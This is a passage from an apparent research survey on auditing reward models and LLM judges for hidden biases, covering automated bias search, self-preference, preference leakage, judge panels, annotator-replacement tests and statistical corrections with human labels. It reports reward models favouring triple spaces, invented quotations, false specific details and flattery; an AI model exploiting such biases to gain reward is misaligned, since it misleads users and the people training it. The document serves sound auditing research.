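This kind of audit can test only features that someone has thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had LLMs propose the features as well as test them. They audited Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time.

The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as requests for Python debugging help or for confirmation of a conspiracy theory, and had LLMs write user prompts for each. Six open models then answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another LLM looked at several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposed features that might explain the differences in score. The researchers did not tell this LLM that they were looking for biases. They also reversed the scores it saw, so it was describing answers that seemed bad but that the reward model had scored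 highly.

To test a feature, the researchers had a rewriting model add it to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. They then measured the average change in the reward model's score and how often the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half. They counted a feature as a bias if the average score rose and the judge preferred the version with the feature less than half the time.

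After each round of the search, the researchers kept the candidates that best combined a high reward with a low judge preference, and had an LLM write variations on them. They tested the final candidates on new prompts, using three rewriting models from different companies because a side effect of one model's rewriting could be mistaken for a preference for the feature.

The search produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics. On a further set of prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest finding was that the reward model often preferred answers with three spaces between words. The search found this preference through a typing error in one sampled answer.

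| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that stopped after testing those two would have found nothing. The model preferred extra spaces in many, but not all, conversational topics.

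Another candidate bias came from questions about plausible events that never happened. The reward model favoured answers with a short made-up quotation from an official or an agency. In one example, the original answer said only that it could not provide information about specific newspaper articles, and the rewritten version added a denial by a fictional editor-in-chief. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy then tested a broader feature they had written themselves, which was the presence of specific but false details about the event. Adding these details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers with them only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2.52-point lead corresponds to a 93% predicted chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

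### Human validation, and what the filter cannot return

No human votes went into these results. LLMs also checked the quality of the rewrites. The researchers kept only candidates they thought people would dislike, and printed randomly chosen examples so that readers could judge them. They expected the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge was capable and broadly shared human values.

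Human votes would probably add little for triple spaces and invented quotations. Other candidates are more debatable, such as the suggestion that users who ask about a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional if the topic is distressing them. Some people would find this patronising and others considerate. If people like a feature and the judge does not, the search may report a reasonable preference as a bias.

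The opposite error is harder to notice. The search discards any feature that the judge prefers at least half the time, however much the reward model overvalues it. In the first example above, the judge chose the feature in 75% of pairs, so the search would not return it, although comparing the rates would show a 5-point gap. Suppose instead that the reward model chose a feature 95% of the time, the judge 55% and people 30%. Comparing the reward model's rate with the judge's would show a 40-point gap, but the search would still discard the feature. Flattery is the most obvious bias that the search could miss, because the judges in the counterfactual study strongly preferred it.

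Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested how many biases the search misses by adding a bonus to a reward model for features such as opening with "Sure" or using lists. The LLM often proposed those features, even when random noise was much larger than the bonus. But in place of the judge they used the same reward model with a penalty for the feature, so this artificial judge disliked every planted bias. The result supports their view that the search probably missed no obvious, widespread biases that the judge dislikes, but it can't show how many it missed because the judge liked them.

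### Other ways to decide what counts as a bias

Some methods identify what affects a model's decisions before anyone judges whether it should. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes such a search for LLMs that make decisions about people. It found effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had documented by hand, as well as effects of fluency and formal writing. Each effect is a candidate for a later audit, because the search doesn't determine whether the effect is wrong. A judge's preferences can't keep a feature off the list at this stage, but the list is longer as a result, and someone still has to evaluate it.

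He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, apply the same idea to reward models. They train an LLM to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, and check each explanation against the reward model's own scores. If the explanation is right, adding the feature it names to the lower-scored response should raise that response's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scored response should lower its score. For the reward model FsfairX, 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. A small Qwen model's explanations passed 32% of the time after initial training and 48% after they trained it on the results of such tests. With failure rates this high, a plausible explanation of a reward model's preference still needs checking.

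He and colleagues then look for biases by keeping only the features that seem unrelated to response quality. A judge doesn't have to dislike a feature for it to be kept, so the method could in principle find a bias that LLM judges share. But the method depends on a judgment of what quality is, and an LLM that counts warmth or detail as part of quality would remove flattery or padding from the list.

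For some features, an audit can test a reward model against correct answers instead of preferences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words on average). Padding does not make a correct answer wrong, so a reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often at either length. An older reward model did better when the correct answer was long, but several newer ones did worse, which suggests that attempts to remove the preference for length had gone too far.

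Fein and colleagues also added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. All five reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hesitant one. Labellers' tastes can't affect which answer is correct, but the method doesn't work for questions without a correct answer, and it can't show how much praise or detail people want.

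### Common origins

Judges and reward models are likely to share biases because both start as pretrained language models, and developers often train both on preference data in which longer, better-organised responses tend to win. LLM labels also make up much of the training data for some reward models, including the one in the automated search.

A reward model can get preferences from the language model it is built on as well as from its labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used each model's scores to rank possible one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", while Gemma-based models gave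 relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models on identical data and settings. They traced it to the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama models assigned to the same words before reward training. In all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes, the Llama model leaned towards "freedom" and the Gemma model towards "love".

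Christian and colleagues did not test LLM judges, and preferences among single words may not carry over to whole responses. But if these preferences also affect judgements, a Llama judge would tend to miss a Llama-based reward model's biases, even if the two shared no training labels. A judge from another model family would then be more likely to detect them.

### Self-preference

Researchers have often found that LLM judges favour their own responses, or those of related models. This bias is hard to measure, since a judge may favour its own family simply because that family writes better responses. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show how much differences in quality can distort the measurement. They had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare responses from all four, with no judge rating its own output. The obvious measure of bias is how much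 more often a judge picks its own family's responses than those of other families. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none, but these scores almost perfectly tracked the quality of each family's responses.

The next comparison used the same responses with different judges. Qwen's responses won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three. Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. In all four families, responses won more often with their own family's judge, by an average of 6.7 points. Controlling for quality with the verdicts of two human annotators, on the comparisons where they agreed, barely changed this estimate.

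Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Judges predicted text from their own model family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is a statistical association, so it does not prove that predictable text causes the preference.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when models judged selections of ready-made ideas instead of text they had written. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But the average advantage was 0.003 on a seven-point scale after the study adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge,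 and excluded two judges whose ratings mostly fell on two adjacent scores.

The two studies are compatible if judges mainly favour familiar wording. Awuni and colleagues' judges could respond to wording, whereas in the story task every model chose from the same sentences. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is not certain.

When Chae and colleagues labelled a selection as the judge's own, the judge scored it 0.29 to 0.57 points higher than when they labelled it as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Auditors can avoid this effect by not telling judges where responses come from.

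Self-preference should affect a comparison between two models more than an audit with counterfactual pairs. If one model writes both versions of a response, both share its style, so the judge's preference for that style largely cancels. The risk is greater when the feature being tested makes text sound more like the judge's own writing. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also score responses partly by how closely the style resembles that of particular language models.

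### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write 30,000 responses, then fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same pair of students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate over Gemini's, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the 50% average of the two. Gemini's win rate for its own student is likewise 20% above that student's average, so the leakage score is 20%.

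For student models built from Mistral 7B, the average score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. The score measures only how the two judges differ, so the near-zero result doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama were fair; they may have had the same preferences.

Li, Sun and colleagues tested Mistral models trained on responses from GPT-4o and Gemini, and found less leakage when the judge was less closely related to the model that generated the training responses.

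| How the writer was related to the judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score fell to 5.2% when the large models only labelled pairs of existing responses and the students learned from those labels through DPO. Students seem to pick up less of a judge's taste from preference labels alone than from full responses, at least with DPO. Li, Sun and colleagues did not test reward models.

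The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' responses, so their bias towards those responses probably did not depend on recognising them. A small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the training had left a recognisable style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove that style, the score between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

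A prompt meant to stop GPT-4 from favouring related student models did not reduce the bias. On human-labelled comparisons, Li, Sun and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 18.3 with the new one. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. Without the human labels, the researchers could not have told which method worked.

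### Panels of judges

Using several judges in an audit cancels out their individual biases only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes of nine judges from seven families overlapped. The judges' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each item was the majority vote of 100 human annotators.

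Let k be the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all judges err on the same items. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

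All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel's majority matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, hardly more than the best single judge did (71.8%). Human annotators' labels seem to be less correlated, since ten of them carried about as much information as four to six independent labels, although this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

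Kohli found a similar result on 1,000 RewardBench comparisons, where the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. The best single judge was right more often than the panel (95.5% against 92.7%), but an auditor would need correct labels to know which judge was best. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the sentence task made their errors more alike.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges in the same family and 0.39 between judges in different families. The three most similar pairs all combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops. Its judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel's 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent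 to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each individual judge.

A panel's majority vote can even strengthen a preference that its members share, although it removes mistakes that go in different directions. Suppose each of three judges independently has a 75% chance of choosing the flattering version of any pair. The majority will choose it 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84% of the time. In the first example above, where the reward model overvalues the feature by 35 points, replacing the single judge with this panel would make the reward model appear to undervalue it by 4 points.

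### Where LLM judges help

LLM judges can still find many biases. A person is unlikely to think of testing triple spaces, and asking people to vote on hundreds of candidate features would cost far more than using an LLM judge. When an LLM judge clearly disfavors a feature that a reward model rewards, the finding is worth following up, and a few human votes can confirm it. An audit that finds no such feature is much weaker evidence that the reward model has no bias.

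A second judge from another family can also help. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, planted misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that most people or leading experts favoured a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B answered first, and a second model read its reasoning before giving the final answer. When the cue was an expert's opinion, Qwen alone was right 66.5% of the time, and adding GPT-4o as the second model raised this to 82.8%.

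Reviews by GPT-4o did not help when the cue was the user's own opinion. Accuracy was 65.5% without a review and 64.0% with one, a difference of three questions out of 200. Reviews by Zhipu AI's GLM-5 raised accuracy to 89.0%. In comparisons between two responses with the same cue, GPT-4o's reviews raised accuracy from 25.5% to 53.0%, which is still close to guessing.

How well a model resisted a misleading cue did not reliably predict how well it corrected another model. Kimi K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time when it answered alone, despite a claim that most people favoured a wrong answer, but when it reviewed Qwen's reasoning on the same kind of question, the final answer was right only 40.0% of the time.

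Wang, Lou and colleagues therefore chose a different reviewer for each type of cue, based on which worked best on part of their data. On the remaining questions, this gave 88.4% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o reviewed everything and 80.5% with no review. To choose, they had to know the type of bias and the correct answers. An auditor who wants to know how much people like flattery or padding has no correct answers to check against, and would need human votes to choose the judge.

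## Testing and correcting LLM labels with human labels

Besides using human votes to choose between judges, an auditor can use a few hundred of them to test whether a judge is good enough to replace a human annotator, and to correct the judge's results if it isn't.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Agreement rates don't settle this question on their own, because there is no accepted rate at which a judge becomes good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items. For preference labels, the steps are:

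1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each comparison, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the annotator left out.
3. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. Equal shares count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's percentage, because LLM labels are cheaper. The judge beats the annotator if its own percentage is still higher by a statistically significant margin.
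5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three people label 100 comparisons, and the auditor tests whether the judge matches two of them as well as the third, Anna, does. The judge matches them better than Anna on 15 comparisons, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. It therefore does at least as well as Anna on 80% of comparisons, and she does at least as well as the judge on 85%. Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance from the human's percentage: 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts, whose time costs more. If Anna is a crowdworker, the judge has to beat 75%. Its 80% is five points higher, but a lead this large would arise by chance about one time in five, so the judge does not beat her. If Anna is an expert, the judge has to beat only 65%, and its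 15-point lead is significant (p = 0.007). Because the judge can beat an expert while matching the other annotators less well than she does, a pass means that it is good enough for the price, not that it is as good as a person.

Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs on ten datasets. None passed the test on MT-Bench, the source of the claim that LLM judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other. GPT-4o came closest, matching the majority label on 68% of comparisons. But this version of MT-Bench had only 120 comparisons with about two labels each, so the result shows only that these labels could not establish that the judges were good enough, not that the judges were worse than people.

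Including a few human labels in the prompt can change whether an LLM judge passes. On ratings of news summaries, no judge passed with instructions alone. With four examples showing the human majority's rating, GPT-4o-mini beat 77% of annotators on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 59%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible judge under this test always gives the majority label. This is sensible if the developer wants one label per comparison, but not if they want to know how much people's tastes vary, because a judge can get a perfect score while showing none of that variation.

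### Annotators who label different items

The test compares the judge with each annotator separately, so every annotator must label a good number of the same items. Large preference datasets often come from many people who label a few comparisons each, and some don't record who gave which label. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 20 datasets they used did not meet this requirement, and they designed a version of the test without it.

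Their test needs at least three human labels per item, from anyone. A program draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It then makes a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the three. It measures agreement in both sets with Krippendorff's alpha, and repeats the whole procedure hundreds of times. If R is the agreement among the human labels, the mixed set may fall short of it by

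margin = 0.1 × (1 − R).

The judge passes if the mixed set stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. On MultiPref, for example, human agreement is 0.28, so the margin is 0.07 and the lowest acceptable agreement in the mixed set is about 0.21. Agreement rose to 0.33 with labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro but fell to 0.12 with labels from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs in 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, judges passed in 71 of the 201 (35%). In 49 of those 71, agreement increased when the judge's label replaced a human label. Judges passed in 95 combinations (47%) when each used whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best on that dataset. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because each judge had several chances to pass on the same labels.

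The test results depended more on the task than on the judge. Every text judge passed the test for star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed it for the persuasiveness of arguments. A pass on one task is therefore little evidence about another, so an auditor should repeat the test for each new kind of label.

One dataset contains human labels for small photographs whose true category is known, which allowed a check against correct answers. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator. Eight of those passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

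### What a pass means

A pass means little when people barely agree with each other, because even a judge that labels at random can pass. Suppose such a judge uses each label as often as people do. Three labels form three pairs, and replacing one human label with the judge's leaves only one pair in which both labels are human. The other two pairs agree no more often than chance would produce, so alpha falls to a third of its original value. If human agreement was 0.40, alpha falls to 0.13, and the judge fails because the loss of 0.27 is far more than the margin of 0.06. If human agreement was only 0.04, alpha falls to 0.013. That loss of 0.027 is well within the margin of 0.096, so the random judge can pass.

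Simulations by Omar and colleagues show the same thing. A random judge never passed the test when human agreement was above 0.1, but passed 62 to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement is lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or voices.

Bias that people and the judge share is harder to deal with. Omar and colleagues simulated people and judges who tended to make the same mistakes on the same items. Judges that made more mistakes than people still passed the test only 2% of the time, so it could detect the extra mistakes, but it can't detect the shared ones. If annotators and the judge both reward confident errors, the judge's labels will agree closely with the annotators' labels.

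A replacement test can also miss a bias that people do not share. The first section described two judges, one whose errors are random and one whose errors lean towards longer responses. If the order of the responses is random, a test based on agreement will give much the same result for both judges. An auditor who cares about length has to count how many errors favour the longer response and how many favour the shorter one.

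Averaging over all annotators can also hide differences between groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all 123 annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Two of the others failed only with Latinx annotators. Both failed narrowly, which is likely to happen occasionally with 13 tests per judge, so these results are a reason to collect more labels from Latinx annotators rather than firm evidence of a difference.

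### Prediction-powered inference

A judge that fails such a test may still be useful, because an auditor can measure its error on a small sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. To estimate how often people prefer a feature, the auditor takes the judge's rate on many pairs and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a few:

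estimated human rate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate on the small set).

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 counterfactual pairs for flattery, and the judge chooses the flattering version in 80% of them. On another 400 pairs, people choose it 50% of the time and the judge 78%. The estimate is

0.80 + (0.50 − 0.78) = 0.52.

On the small set, the judge chooses flattery 28 percentage points more often than people do, so the auditor subtracts 28 points from the judge's rate on the large set. The result is 52%, two points higher than the 50% from the human votes alone. The difference arises because the judge happened to choose flattery slightly less often on the small set than on the large one, and the method adjusts for that.

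If a reward model also chooses the flattering version in 80% of the 10,000 pairs, its estimated bias is 28 points relative to the corrected human rate. Comparing the model with the judge instead would give an estimate of zero.

To get a confidence interval, let N be the size of the large set and n the size of the small one. The variance of the estimate is

(variance of the judge's choices) / N + (variance of the human-minus-judge differences) / n.

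The judge's choices have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, which adds almost nothing to the standard error once divided by 10,000. Most of the error comes from the differences between the person's and the judge's choices on the 400 pairs. Each difference is −1 if only the judge chose flattery, +1 if only the person did, and 0 if they agreed. The variance of these differences depends on how often the two disagreed, which can't be calculated from the rates of 50% and 78% alone. If only the judge chose flattery on 30% of the pairs and only the person did on 2%, they disagreed on 32%, and the variance is 0.32 − 0.28² = 0.24. The standard error is then the square root of 0.16/10,000 + 0.24/400, or 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 57%.

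That interval is no narrower than the 45% to 55% interval from the 400 human votes alone, so the 10,000 judge labels add no precision in this example. The table shows how the result changes with the rate of disagreement. The last column gives the number of human votes that would be equally precise on their own.

| Judge's rate | Disagreement with people | Margin of error | Equivalent human votes |
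|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 28% (the least possible) | ±4.5 points | 480 |
| 78% | 32% | ±4.9 points | 400 |
| 78% | 50% (unrelated choices) | ±6.4 points | 230 |
| 52% | 10% | ±3.2 points | 910 |

A judge whose rate is 28 points too high must disagree with people on at least 28% of pairs, so using it can never greatly reduce the number of human votes needed. If its choices are unrelated to people's, using it makes the estimate less precise. With a judge that usually picks the same response as people, as in the last row, 400 human votes give an estimate as precise as more than 800 would without the judge.

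A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids the loss by giving the human labels more weight. In the 32% case, the best weight for the judge's adjustment is about ½, so the estimate becomes 0.50 + ½ × (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.51, and the margin of error falls slightly, to 4.4 points.

These methods require the small set to be a random sample from the same population as the large one. Suppose the judge overrates flattery by 28 points on personal questions and not at all on factual ones, and the large set contains equal numbers of both. The judge's average error is then 14 points, and the true human rate is 66%. If people label only personal questions, the auditor will subtract 28 points from the judge's 80% and report 52%, and the confidence interval won't account for the mistake. The same problem arises if people label only the pairs on which a model was wrong or uncertain. Choosing such pairs is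 useful for training, as in Skywork's data collection, but an auditor who estimates an average from them has to correct for how they were chosen.

### Modelling the gap

Subtracting an average corrects the overall rate but not the judge's choice on any particular pair. For that, an auditor needs a model of when the judge and people differ. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that the judge responds to the same underlying preference as people, plus some features that affect the judge differently. For two responses without ties, their model is

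judge's log-odds = β × people's log-odds + γ × feature.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The number γ measures how much more the feature affects the judge's labels than people's labels, and β measures how strongly the judge's labels depend on the preference that the judge and people share.

Suppose the judge gives the longer response an 80% chance of being better, which is a log-odds of 1.39. If β is 1 and the length difference adds 1 to the judge's log-odds, people's log-odds are 0.39 and the corrected probability is 60%. If β is 2, meaning the judge also reacts twice as strongly as people do, people's log-odds are 0.19 and the corrected probability is 55%.

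To fit the model, Maia Polo and colleagues first get the judge's probability for each choice, either from the probabilities that the LLM assigns to its possible answers or by asking the LLM many times and counting its answers. They then run a logistic regression that predicts the human labels from the judge's log-odds and the features, which also gives a significance test for each feature. With several features in the model, an auditor can check, for example, whether the judge still overvalues length after accounting for formatting.

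They tried this with six judges on Chatbot Arena and on BigGen Bench, a collection of responses with human ratings. They found systematic gaps between the judges and humans, and the corrected judgements matched the human ratings better than the raw ones. The correction still helped somewhat when the regression had no features and could only rescale the judge's confidence.

A γ of zero means that the judge gives a feature the same weight as people do, not that it ignores the feature. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that this is the right target, because removing a preference that people share would move the judge further from human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair of reward models seems to have removed a preference for structure that people share.

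The regression can test only the features the auditor includes. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes HUB-J, a method that uses human labels to find candidate features instead of starting from a list of known biases. It looks for features that explain where people and the judge disagree. It then takes comparisons on which they agree, edits the responses to change one feature, and measures how much the judge's decision shifts. A regression removes the estimated effect without retraining the judge. The method found both known and new biases, and reduced the number of decisions that a bias had reversed.

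Starting from cases where people disagree with the judge avoids a weakness of the automated search in the previous section, which discarded any feature that the judge favored. If people reject flattery and the judge rewards it, the method examines those comparisons first. But an edit can also change which response people would prefer, so a change in the judge's decision is not always a mistake. New human votes on some of the edited pairs would show how often such a change is a mistake.

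### Correcting a judge group by group

A judge's confidence is calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives the first response a 75% chance of being preferred, people choose the first response 75% of the time. A judge can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident about long responses, if it is underconfident about short ones. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that uses human labels to calibrate the judge within many groups at once.

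For example, one group might contain comparisons in which the first response is longer and the judge is about 75% confident in it. If people chose the first response in only 60% of them, the method lowers the judge's confidence by about 15 points. Groups can overlap, because a comparison can involve both a longer response and one from the judge's own model family, so the method repeats the corrections until no large error remains. The user doesn't have to name the groups. The method also looks for patterns in the judge's errors using a numerical summary of how the two responses differ in meaning.

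The experiments used five preference datasets and one main judge, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B. They tested each correction on comparisons not used to fit it. The table shows the median reduction in the worst group's calibration error. The other methods included showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders and adjusting for length.

| Bias | CaLLM | Best result of any other method |
|---|---|---|
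| Position | 64% | 36% |
| Length | 60% | 22% |
| Judge's own model family | 46% | 31% |

Accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Most of the other methods in the table use no human labels, so part of the advantage comes from having them. But CaLLM also did better than ordinary calibration, which uses the same labels without dividing them into groups. Naming the groups reduced the remaining length error by about another third on average.

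The method needs a fair number of labels. The gains were largest on the biggest datasets, which have tens of thousands of comparisons, and smallest on MT-Bench, which has 709. The method also reproduces any errors in the labels it learns from. One of the five datasets was RewardBench, where GPT-4's scores decided some of the labels, so calibrating to that dataset partly means learning to agree with GPT-4.

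A correction that works on ordinary comparisons may also fail in an audit that uses counterfactual pairs. A judge calibrated on ordinary comparisons would reflect people's frequent liking for longer responses, and would probably still overrate the padding that people tend to reject in counterfactual pairs. The auditor needs human votes on counterfactual pairs to correct the judge for them.

### Training on corrected labels

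Developers can use the same idea in training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to direct preference optimisation (DPO). They calculate the usual loss on a large set of LLM labels. On a smaller set with both kinds of label, they measure how much the loss changes when the LLM labels replace the human ones, and subtract that:

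corrected loss = loss with LLM labels on the large set − (loss with LLM labels − loss with human labels on the small set).

This has the same form as prediction-powered inference, with a loss in place of a rate. The first section's length-biased judge favoured the longer response 70% of the time, while people favoured it 50% of the time. If length is the reward model's only input, the labels affect the Bradley-Terry loss only by how often the longer response wins. The correction changes that rate to 0.70 + (0.50 − 0.70) = 0.50, which removes the reward model's bonus for length.

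The human labels often come from an older dataset of other models' responses. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each human-labelled comparison by how much more likely the current model is to write the two responses than the model that wrote them. This relaxes the condition that both sets have the same distribution, but the weights become unreliable if the older data contain hardly any responses like the current model's.

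In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly reversed 40% of the labels in human-labelled datasets to imitate an LLM judge. They then restored the correct label on a fifth of the comparisons. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each policy's response to a reference response, at the less random of two sampling settings.

| Training method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.8% | 44.0% |
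| DPO on the mixed labels | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| DPO with the correction | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| DPO on all the correct labels | 80.4% | 68.0% |

The correction recovered nearly all of the loss. The labels were reversed at random, though, so the errors did not favour length or any other feature. The experiment shows that the method can handle random noise, but it doesn't test how well the method removes a systematic bias.

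In another experiment, a small Qwen model supplied the LLM labels and a larger one stood in for the human labellers. The two agreed on 62% of comparisons, and the small model's errors were probably partly systematic. The win rate was 72.3% with mixed labels, 79.1% with the correction and 83.7% with only the larger model's labels. But the larger model also judged the results, so the experiment shows only that the correction moves a policy towards the larger model's preferences.

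None of these experiments includes a comparison with the human labels alone. Judging by the earlier table, this matters because a judge that often disagrees with people can add more noise than information. With two equally popular options and 40% of the labels reversed, the differences between the two kinds of label have a higher variance (0.40) than the human labels (0.25). DPO on the correct fifth of the labels might therefore have done about as well as the corrected method.

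Xia and colleagues also propose a method that does not assume the Bradley-Terry formula and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses. This method also did better than training on mixed labels, but on summaries it reached only 71.7%, compared with 66.2% for mixed labels and 85.3% for correct labels. An LLM supplied the "human" labels in those tests because the method needs labels for responses that the policy writes during training.

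### An audit procedure

An audit that combines human and LLM labels can follow five steps, illustrated here with a developer who wants to know whether a reward model overvalues flattery.

1. Choose the target population. The developer decides whose preferences count, such as the product's users or a group of experts, and which prompts matter. The prompts should be a random sample of real requests. If flattery matters most in conversations about personal plans, the developer can sample more of those, but should report them separately or weight them back to their true share.

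2. Sample pairs that isolate the feature. The developer can compare two rewrites of each response, one with flattery added and one with it removed, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, preferably using rewriting models from several companies. People should read some of the pairs to check that the facts and the length have stayed the same.

3. Collect several human votes on a random subset, chosen before anyone looks at the judge's or the reward model's choices. The annotators see the two versions in random order and can call a tie. Three votes on each of 400 pairs would cost about $1,560 at the price per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimate. If the developer wanted only the average rate, one vote on each of 1,200 pairs would be at least as precise. Several votes per pair also show which pairs divide people, so the developer should keep every vote and not just the majority.

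4. Report the reward model's rate (m), the human rate (h) and the judge's rate (j) separately, with confidence intervals. If m is 80%, h is 52% and j is 78%, the reward model overvalues flattery by 28 points and the judge by 26. Reporting only m − j would reduce this to a two-point difference. If j had turned out close to h, and the judge had usually agreed with people on single pairs, the developer could use it to extend the audit to more pairs about flattery. Other features would need their own human votes.

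5. Test direction as well as agreement. Suppose the reward model differs from the human majority on 132 of the 400 pairs. If it chose flattery on 122 of them and people chose it on the other 10, it clearly leans towards flattery. If its errors had no direction, the larger group would rarely exceed 77. Another reward model might also differ from the majority on 132 pairs, but with 66 in each direction. Its overall rate would match people's, yet it would choose differently from them on a third of the pairs. Some of those differences come from close votes, so the developer should also check how often a single annotator differs from the majority of the others. Training a reward model to give flattery less credit would help with the 122-to-10 split. It would not help with the even split, where the reward model needs examples of when people welcome praise and when they don't.
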